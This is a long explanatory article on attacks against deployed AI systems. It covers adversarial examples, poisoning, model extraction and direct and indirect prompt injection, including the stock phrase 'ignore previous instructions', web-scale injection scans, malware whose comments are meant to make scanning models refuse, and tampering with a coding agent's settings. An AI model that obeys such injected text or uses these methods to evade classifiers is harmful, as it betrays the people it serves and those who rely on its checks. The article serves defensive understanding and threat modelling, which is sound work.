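# Hacking and spoofing of deployed AI systems: how technology companies anticipate and weigh the threat

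## What does it mean to hack or spoof an AI system?

To hack or spoof an AI system is to deliberately make it give a wrong answer, take an action its owner did not intend, or give away something its owner meant to keep. Companies such as Google and Meta use AI to filter mail, find forbidden posts, match faces, answer customers and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. Most of these products rely on a machine-learning model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A computer fits those settings to examples because nobody could write the rules by hand.

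Attacks on AI differ from attacks that use AI. A fraudster who prompts a bank's chatbot to disclose another customer's balance is attacking the chatbot, while one who has a chatbot write convincing letters is misusing it.

### The model and the system around it

A deployed AI system includes a model, the components that supply its input and act on its output, and the rules, permissions, other software and human reviewers that surround them. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses the example of a car that reads road signs. A camera takes a picture, a program turns the picture into a grid of numbers, the model assigns a probability to each kind of sign, and further code uses the most likely answer to decide whether to brake.

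An attacker can target any part of an AI system. Someone who uses a flaw in a self-driving car's wireless software to send commands straight to the brakes has hacked the car without touching the model. Altering a stop sign so that the model classifies it as a yield sign spoofs the model, even though all the code runs as written.

That makes repair harder, because a programmer can replace a faulty line of code, but a misread sign results from millions of fitted numbers, none of which is the fault on its own. The amount of harm depends mostly on the rest of the system. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that the altered stop sign is dangerous if the car lacks failsafes such as a map of known stop signs. Even a chatbot that follows its instructions perfectly can do damage if the company has let it change customers' accounts without checking who is asking.

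### The main kinds of attack

The vocabulary is fairly settled. The usual reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. According to an OECD summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive AI (models that classify or score things). For generative AI (models that write text or make images), it adds supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and the security of agents, which are language models that can use tools to act as well as answer.

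Evasion means getting a forbidden input past a model that should catch it, as when a spammer misspells words that a mail filter would otherwise recognize as spam. The altered message is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. The change must preserve the attacker's purpose, so spam must stay readable and a disguised virus must still run. Painting a yield sign over a stop sign would not produce an adversarial example, because the model would be right to classify it as a yield sign.

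An attacker spoofs a recognition system by getting it to accept something false as genuine, such as a photograph of a phone's owner held up to the phone's face unlock.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker corrupts the data or feedback it learns from. For example, a spammer could use thousands of email accounts to mark his own advertisements as "not spam" to try to poison any filter that learns from those reports.

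In model extraction, also called a distillation attack, the attacker tries to copy the model itself. A firm that put millions of questions to ChatGPT and trained a cheaper chatbot on the answers would be copying abilities it had not paid to develop. Attackers can also use a copy to practice other attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, describes attackers who collect a classifier's decisions, train a surrogate on them, develop adversarial examples against the surrogate and then try them on the original.

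Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The attacker uses text or images to make the model follow their instructions instead of those of the people who set it up. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the product, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and promise a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the model will later read for someone else. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The recruiter is an innocent victim, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that this may well be true of the user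 in indirect attacks generally.

### Why a small change can mislead a classifier

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. A score above zero means, for example, "forbidden item".

An attacker who knows the weights can add a tiny amount ε to every input with a positive weight and subtract ε from every input with a negative one. Each of these changes pushes the score the same way, by ε|wᵢ|. With n inputs and a mean weight size of m, the score therefore rises by

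ε × Σ|wᵢ| = ε × n × m.

Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score by the same amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. No single input changes by more than ε, but the total shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, and pictures have a great many.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Ordinary image files store each number in 256 steps, which makes 1/255 the smallest possible change on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the mean size of a weight is 0.01. Then the score moves by

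(1/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9,

though no pixel has changed visibly. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a shift of that size is enough to go from about 5% confidence (a score of −3) to about 95% (a score of 2.9).

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than when an attacker chooses the signs. So a classifier can handle grainy photographs well, pass every ordinary test, and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

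Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of the altered ones. The changes were a quarter of the full range from black to white, far larger than 1/255, but people could still read the digits.

Modern image models are deep networks, which pass the input through many layers of calculation and are not linear. To attack these, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how the model's error changes with each input number (its gradient), then moved every number by ε in the direction that increased the error. A change equivalent to the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly.

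That last inference is doubtful, and the worked example is best read as an intuition, not a proof. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that an image and its altered version do not lie in the same linear region of the network. The network was markedly less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers a different explanation. It averaged the perturbations from several networks and found shapes that people could recognise, including a frog. On that account, the changes carry faint traces of another object rather than being meaningless specks that happen to add up. The paper does not rule out other causes, and the two accounts could both be partly right. Neither result makes the attack weaker, and it is still unclear why the attack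 works so well on deep networks.

The calculation above also assumes a white-box attack, meaning one made with full knowledge of the model. Outsiders rarely have that knowledge, but they can often succeed without it because adversarial examples tend to carry over from one model to another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered images of digits to fool one small network and then tested them on a second network of a different size. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong. It made no errors on digits with random noise, even though the noise was stronger than the alterations. A success rate of one in five is good enough for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts, so a black-box attack, made with no inside knowledge of the model, is a realistic worry for a company that keeps its model secret.

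### Why a language model can take data for an instruction

Prompt injection, by contrast, is possible because a language model receives all its input as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. That stream includes the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the model is asked to summarise. Developers label the parts, but the labels are also tokens in the stream. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's source largely from its style, even when the label indicates a different source.

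A model can follow instructions in the text it is processing even when no attacker put them there. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) gave models a paragraph about a disappointing product launch and asked whether its tone was positive, negative or neutral. The paragraph ended with a stray request to say what a group of crows is called. Several models, including GPT-4, classified the tone and then answered "murder". In another test, a model summarising mail received a friendly message that asked for a confirmation, and sent one.

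They scored each model on the stray questions it answered when they appeared among the instructions. The score is the share of those questions that the model ignored when they appeared in the data instead. Without special precautions, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The models date from 2024, so these numbers are out of date. Developers have since put much work into training models to rank instructions above data, which David C describes as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have it.

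Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers have mostly fixed it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller with the right whistle could control the switch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases were similarly vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example in the name field. Programmers now send the command and the name separately, and the database never treats the name as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for language models. A program can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but English has no such grammar, and developers train language models to follow instructions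 wherever they appear.

An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data, so that the word "send" in an e-mail has a different embedding from "send" in a command. This reduced the average success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The improvement came without any training against attacks, which supports the diagnosis that models are vulnerable because they don't separate instructions from data. But the redesign is still far from a complete defense, and the tests used fairly small open models.

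A recent preprint goes further and claims that no complete cure exists inside models of the present type. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how reliably anyone could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a passage came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

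½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap means some errors. For the raw embeddings of an ordinary model the overlap is certain, because both kinds of text use words like "the" and "write". For the deeper layers, where the model's decisions take shape, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, so the result is weaker than its title suggests. It also concerns perfect prevention only, and it exempts systems in which separate software decides what the model may do. David C reaches a similar view by a less formal route: prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and designers should plan to limit the damage.

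### From spam filters to agents

Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an e-mail could defeat a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. Fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials had fooled fingerprint readers even earlier. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside pictures. Filter makers responded with software that read text in images, and the spammers then added noise to the pictures to defeat that software. The subject became much more widely known after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that deep networks, which had just become the best image classifiers available, had the same weakness. They altered a random selection of photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and the network labelled every one an ostrich. In September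 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described a demonstration by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence included an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Within days, as Willison noted on his weblog, pranksters had derailed a Twitter bot called Remoteli.io in the same way. The AI Incident Database (2022) also lists the episode. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) then introduced the indirect form and showed, apparently for the first time, an injection that arrived inside a picture. Since then companies have connected language models to mailboxes, browsers and payment systems. David C advises anyone who builds such an agent to assume the worst case, in which a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has.

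## Who attacks deployed AI systems, and what have they done?

People attack deployed AI systems to make money, to rise in search results, to amuse themselves, to copy a rival's product or to serve a government. The public record of these attacks is patchy. It includes attacks that worked against live products, detected attempts with unknown results, and a much larger number of demonstrations by researchers, which prove that an attack is possible but not that anyone uses it. Much of the evidence comes from the companies under attack, which decide what to publish.

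### Spammers and fraudsters

Spammers have been attacking these systems the longest, and some have tried to mislead Gmail's filter with false "not spam" reports. Fraudsters have used Meta's AI support tool to take over Instagram accounts. Not all attackers are criminals. In 2019, some Instagram users got nudity past the site's filter.

The closest look at how these attackers work is a study of phishing, in which a fraudster builds a web page that imitates a bank or a shop to collect passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector to find out whether anyone outside a laboratory uses a model's gradient to attack it.

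The detector analyses screenshots of web pages. It uses several image classifiers, each with one job, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form, and combines their results into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The system blocks or allows the clear cases automatically and sends the doubtful ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it handled hundreds of thousands of pages. It gave doubtful scores to 9,174 of the pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets.

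Two of the researchers inspected these pages one at a time, asking of each whether it could be an adversarial example, and stopped when they had 100 that might be. That took about 4,600 pages. The others had confused the detector merely by being unfamiliar, for instance because they showed a logo that was missing from its training data. In the 100 evasive pages the researchers counted these tricks:

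| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires knowledge of the model. Blurring, cropping and stretching mostly stop software from reading the company's name in the picture, as spammers were already doing to mail filters in 2005. These real attacks partly succeeded because they stopped the detector from deciding on its own, although it did not clear the pages.

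Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how attackers made any of the pages. A blurred logo could be the output of an elaborate calculation, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They think this is unlikely, because a fraudster has little reason to run such a calculation when simply blurring the logo would work.

That reasoning is sensible, but a more important limitation than the caveat is that the sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain. Analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently labelled harmless, and a well-calculated adversarial example is designed to produce that kind of confident error. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but rather weak evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. At the same rate, the full 9,174 pages would include about 200 evasive ones.

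The same researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched the keyword "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". These counts are a poor measure of how often attacks happen. Journalists are more likely to write that somebody "tricked" a filter than "evaded" it, and a company that quickly repairs its filter after a spammer gets past it has no reason to tell anyone.

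Skilled people can beat phishing detectors. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages so that each looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. They could see each detector's score but not how the detector worked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The rules rewarded the fewest queries, and the winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, took the full 42 days. They had meant to build copies of the detectors to practise on, but that would have used too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web code instead. The contestant who came third worked alone and finished on day 12. Although the competition was only a demonstration, it suggests why fraudsters stay with simple methods. Research papers often measure an attack by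 the number of queries it needs, but someone who attacks systems for a living also has to consider how long it takes.

### Pranksters, site owners and search manipulators

Pranksters carried out the best-known attack. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users fed it racist and abusive material. Tay repeated some of it on request and produced more of its own, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. The attack needed no technical skill, and neither did the pranks that succeeded against the Remoteli.io bot in 2022.

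Indirect prompt injection lets pranksters manipulate a bot without talking to it. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for such injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month.

Injections are hard to find by searching, because most pages that contain a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" are articles about prompt injection. So after searching for a range of stock phrases, Google had Gemini, its language model, judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and then had people check the results.

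Most of the rest was fairly tame. Some authors hid a line telling AI assistants to change their tone of voice. Others wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context, which Google counts as benign. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and at least one of these texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Some sites contained instructions for AI agents to stay away, and one had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste the money of whoever runs them.

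Google classed two groups of injections as malicious. A small number tried to steal data, and Google's example is a site owner's experiment. Several others told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought the example it gave was unlikely to work. It found no significant number of injections using the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. None of these attempts is known to have succeeded, because a scan of web pages cannot show what happened to the systems that read them.

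Google repeated the scan on several snapshots of the Common Crawl archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest, which may be right, but it published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive omits pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so the scan missed most of social media, where people have also seen injections. Google reserved social media for a separate study.

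Khodayari et al. (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the same archive's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches by hand, labelling near-identical ones as a group. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, about eight per million, and on 285 of nearly 25 million sites.

Site operators had written about 81% of these themselves. Another 18% were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other contributions from users. On the open web, then, strangers rarely put instructions in someone else's page, although that is how indirect injection is usually pictured.

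The researchers then added injections they had found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted the injections by apparent aim, and an injection could have more than one, so the numbers overlap.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
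| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common text tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the main targets are crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, and that the main conflict is between people who publish material and companies that gather it automatically. A site owner who feeds garbage to an uninvited scraper would call it self-defence, and whether the owner counts as an attacker depends on whose side one takes. The technique is the same either way, and a user whose assistant reads the page for an innocent reason could get the garbage too.

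Search manipulators are a smaller group, and the count of injections overstates their number. Of the 1,521 promotional injections, 541 were on a single site and used the same wording, which called the page the authoritative source on its subject and told the model to trust no other. Another 502 demanded a positive review. Job applicants, a common example in discussions of prompt injection, account for 48, on 23 sites. A web crawl would miss most CVs, however, because applicants usually send them privately.

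The study found almost no data theft, which agrees with Google's finding. But both studies searched for known phrases, so they would miss an instruction worded in an unusual way, and a careful thief has the strongest reason to word one that way. Neither could search e-mail or private documents, where a thief targeting one particular company would be more likely to plant an instruction.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models had to summarise pages that contained them. These trials were a demonstration, not a record of harm. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, which distinguishes headings from hidden comments, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

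Even the lower rates matter to an attacker who can wait. If a page has a 1% chance of misleading each assistant that reads it, and a thousand assistants read it independently, about ten will follow its instructions. If those instructions are to output random numbers, the result is ten useless summaries. An instruction to delete files would do far more harm, but only if the assistants had permission to delete them.

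### Commercial rivals

Rival companies mostly want the model itself. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in what Google considers a single campaign of model extraction.

The attackers were after Gemini's reasoning, the working that the model writes out before it answers. Google normally shows users only a summary of it. The full version would be useful to anyone training a copy, because the copy could learn the steps as well as the results. The attackers told Gemini that the language of its "thinking content" had to match the language of the question, apparently to make it print all of its reasoning. The questions covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says that its systems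 recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning, but no outsider has confirmed this.

The attempts have since grown. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* reports that, according to Google's September 2026 edition, some campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts, about a thousand times the size of the February case. The attackers spread their prompts across thousands of stolen logins and fraudulent accounts so that no single account would reveal the operation.

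Google's February edition attributes the copying to researchers and private companies around the world, but names none. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying their models on an industrial scale. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Chinese developers were doing the same to Google's newest models and that Google was banning suspicious accounts. That account is second-hand and relies on two unnamed people, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse.

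The word "attack" is also debatable. Training one model on another's answers is a standard technique that Google researchers described in 2015, and Google sells tools for doing it. Google considers it an attack when it is done without permission. Its terms of service forbid this, and Google (2026) calls it "a type of corporate espionage". But the company has to infer a user's purpose from the prompts, which is easy when thousands of fake accounts send 100 million of them. It might be harder to tell a university group testing a model in thirty languages from a small copying operation.

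### Criminal gangs and governments

In the same February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not seen "advanced persistent threat" groups directly attack frontier models (the most capable ones) or generative AI products. These groups are skilled, long-running hacking teams, most of which work for governments. They often used Gemini to research their targets and write code, which is misuse of the product rather than an attack on it.

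The later editions undermine that statement only in part. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described frontier models as "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said nobody had found a breakthrough way past their core security. But attackers had turned to the software that connects models to other systems.

OpenClaw is an AI agent that users extend with add-on packages called skills. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported skills that secretly ran an attacker's code. A malicious skill has the same wide access to the user's computer as the agent. These skills were in circulation, but Google does not say how many victims there were. OpenClaw now has VirusTotal scan every skill published in its marketplace.

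A criminal group known as TeamPCP did more measurable damage. In late March 2026 it claimed responsibility for planting malicious code in several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which lets a company's programs connect to many language models through one gateway. The code stole passwords and access keys from companies that installed it, and the group made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on numerous cases. The attack succeeded against the systems around AI models and did not involve fooling a model.

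Later malware from the same group does involve the model. According to ITmedia's Japanese article on the September edition, *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a program named DUSTMAKER hides files in the folders where AI coding assistants read their settings, so that the assistant runs the attacker's commands.

DUSTMAKER also carries a prompt injection aimed at defenders. Some security companies now use language models to read suspicious code, so its developers put extreme requests in the code's comments, which have no effect when the code runs. They apparently hoped the scanner's model would refuse the requests and stop reading the code. Google's analysts describe this as an attempt, and there are no reports that it worked. The technique uses one safety measure, the model's refusals, to disable another, the malware scan. A model with stricter rules about what it will read could be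 easier to stop this way.

The September edition describes other gangs that broke into companies, stole AI models, prompts and source code along with other data, and threatened to publish it all unless the victims paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* lists victims in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media, in North America and Europe. These were ordinary thefts that happened to include AI, but they matter for evasion because a stolen model makes a white-box attack possible.

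Governments have similar interests. The same article reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6508, working for the Chinese state, targeted unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. This was espionage against the people who build AI systems and did not involve an attack on a deployed system.

A case from Google's November edition comes closer. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, a North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The group altered the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on its victims' machines so that starting the agent also downloaded a back door. To hide its activity, the group apparently named some of its stolen access "Microsoft Copilot", after another AI assistant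 that a company might well use.

The February statement is no longer true if it means that no such group attacks AI products, because a state's hackers tampered with Claude Code, which is a generative AI product. They did so by changing a file that sets what the program runs at startup, as they could have done with any program that has such a file, rather than by manipulating the model itself. Google has not announced a case of a state attacking a frontier model directly, so the statement may still hold in that narrower sense.

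Google's silence is only moderately reassuring, because Google sees only attacks on its own products and on the networks of clients who call it in. It also sells security services and AI models, which gives it a reason to describe the threat as growing and its models as withstanding attacks. If a government had planted a well-hidden injection in a document for another company's assistant to read, Google would probably not know, and the victim might not either.

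## What goes into a threat model for an AI system?

No company can prepare for every possible attacker, so its engineers have to decide which ones to plan for and record that decision in a threat model. It usually describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, the four elements that Apruzzese and colleagues list.

The goal is what the attacker wants from the system. A spammer will accept any verdict other than "spam", so his attack is untargeted. Someone who wants a face-recognition gate to mistake her for a particular employee needs one specific wrong answer. This is a targeted attack, which is normally harder. Other attackers want to copy the model or find out whether a certain person's records were in its training data.

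Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model uses) and the learning algorithm. Capabilities are what the attacker can change and observe. Some attackers can alter the training data, while others can only send inputs and read the answers. An attacker who sees a score drop from 0.83 to 0.79 can tell that the last change helped, but one who sees only "blocked" cannot. Strategy is how the attacker uses this knowledge and these capabilities, such as calculating a gradient if they have the model or training a surrogate if they don't.

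The rules of the 2021 phishing contest fixed the first three elements and left the strategy to the contestants. The goal was a score below 0.1 from every detector, and contestants could make unlimited submissions.

### How much does the attacker know?

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge on a scale from white-box (everything) through grey-box to black-box (nothing), but they define these terms differently. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from papers on evasion and found that some contradict each other. In one paper, a white-box attacker has the model and its training data. In another, the attacker has the model but not the data, and a third paper calls almost the same attacker grey-box. One black-box attacker starts with no substitute models or data, while another has ready-made models trained for the same task. Success rates for "black-box" attacks may therefore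 not be comparable between papers.

Papers that call an attack "white-box" or "black-box" also often leave unclear what the box contains. Most mean the model alone, but an attacker deals with the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the step that shrinks a picture before it reaches the model. Xiao and colleagues made large pictures that turned into pictures of something else when the software resized them. The attack succeeded even though the model labelled the small picture correctly. Somebody who knew every weight in that model but not how the software resized pictures would have had only limited knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop the box terms and have researchers state whether the attacker has "perfect", "limited" or "zero" knowledge of each component.

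Under all these definitions, the attacker is assumed to be able to tell what happened. An attacker can't do so with what Apruzzese and colleagues call an invisible system, which ordinary users cannot observe or control. Users may not know whether the system acted on them, when, why, or what changed. For example, when a program monitors an office network, an odd connection might raise an alarm that an administrator reads the next day, or it might have no effect at all. The person who made the connection sees the same thing either way. Meta's spam defences are largely of this type, and they can respond differently to the same post on different occasions.

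An attacker who gets no reliable answer can't easily work out which change helped, so methods that depend on thousands of quick queries become much less effective. But hiding a detector doesn't fully protect it. Blurred logos confused the commercial phishing detector whose logs Apruzzese and colleagues examined, even though it was invisible to fraudsters. A determined fraudster could also buy the security company's product, open his own page and wait to see whether it was added to the blocklist. Invisibility also hurts honest users, since someone whose post is removed by mistake gets no reliable answer either.

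### What may the attacker change?

Much of the research on adversarial examples has assumed an attacker who makes tiny changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that this attacker hardly exists. Four of the five authors worked at Google. They found well over fifty papers on defences that shared roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input x with the correct label y, and looks for a change δ that solves

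maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the model's error and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The limit ε is meant to keep the change hard to see, though in later papers people could often see it.

Real attackers can usually choose which input to start from, and most don't care whether anyone notices the change. The standard example in this literature is a stop sign. Fooling a car with a subtle alteration to the sign takes expertise and may not work on whichever car comes along. Anyone can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which hides it from every car. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

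The limit on size is also a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes many pixel values and so counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a television |
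| Any input that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that has to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Any input that carries a certain content or payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | Whatever will open a stolen phone's face unlock |

Gilmer and colleagues tested the difference between the top two rows on what was then the best defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers had built it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by as much as they liked. People could still read the digits, but the defence failed every time. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and typically found an error within six queries. These results show that a defence that is robust under one threat model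 may give very little protection under another. They are not a fair test of the designers' claims, which never covered such changes.

An attacker can use even less effort by submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences in the survey made the model slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures, which helps this attacker.

A later survey suggests that research moved only part of the way towards real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 1,550 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers were already active. A fifth included experiments on real systems, and more than a quarter never mentioned cost. But a growing number gave the attacker realistic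 limits, such as a restricted number of queries. The survey didn't count how many papers required invisible changes, so it supports Gilmer and colleagues only indirectly. It also ends before the term "prompt injection" was coined.

### The case for planning for the worst

Researchers who study powerful attackers reasonably reply that today's attackers are a poor guide to tomorrow's. A company can keep its model secret for years and then lose it in a break-in, as the victims of recent extortion gangs did. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper thought it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only because attackers haven't found out what it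 is.

Calculated attacks can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Apruzzese and colleagues reprint a 2022 exchange in which Battista Biggio, a pioneer of the field, made this point to staff of the security firm Sophos. He agreed that real malware detectors are more complicated than those in research papers, but he thought it important for people to know that models do not learn what their builders expect.

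Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in the 2018 paper. They suspected that a model with more errors overall must be easier to attack. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find one easily, repeat it and use it against other models. He thought designers should estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose a model accordingly.

The paper includes an example of that estimate, from work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. They compared an ordinary image classifier with a hardened one that made more errors on normal pictures and fewer on attacked ones. Let a be the reduction in the error rate on attacked pictures, b the increase on normal ones and p the share of pictures that are attacks. Hardening reduces the total number of errors if

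p × a > (1 − p) × b.

The break-even point was p = 7.1%, which means that a was about 13 times b. If one upload in a thousand is an attack, hardening would cause more errors than it prevented, and would be worthwhile only if missing an attack did about 76 times as much harm as misjudging an honest picture. That seems unlikely for a holiday-photo album, but could easily be true for a filter against child abuse images. The 7.1% applies to one attack on one pair of models, and a stronger attack would change it.

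Secrets do leak, so the reply is convincing about what an attacker might know, but it is a much weaker defence of the tiny-change rules. Those rules assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model but cannot crop the picture. This is not the worst case, because an attacker who can make any change can also make a small one. A company planning for the worst case would start from the bottom of the table.

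### One banned picture, three threat models

If a photo-sharing site bans nudity and runs every upload through a classifier, the defence it needs depends on the attacker it is trying to stop.

In the first threat model, the attacker has a specific picture and may change it only in ways that nobody can see. He has a copy of the classifier and uses its gradient to find the change. The weak point is the model itself, so the site should train it on pictures altered in this way until small changes no longer affect its classifications, although this causes some extra mistakes on honest uploads. It is hard to say who this attacker would be, because people who post forbidden pictures rarely mind if viewers can tell that the pictures were edited.

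In the second, a harasser wants to post an intimate photograph of a former partner. He can change the picture in any way that leaves her recognisable and the picture worth looking at, such as cropping it, mirroring it, putting a wide border round it or photographing it off a screen. The experiment with the digits suggests that training against invisible changes will not help much. The site should train the classifier on many kinds of visible editing and keep a few kinds back to test how well it works on edits it was not trained on.

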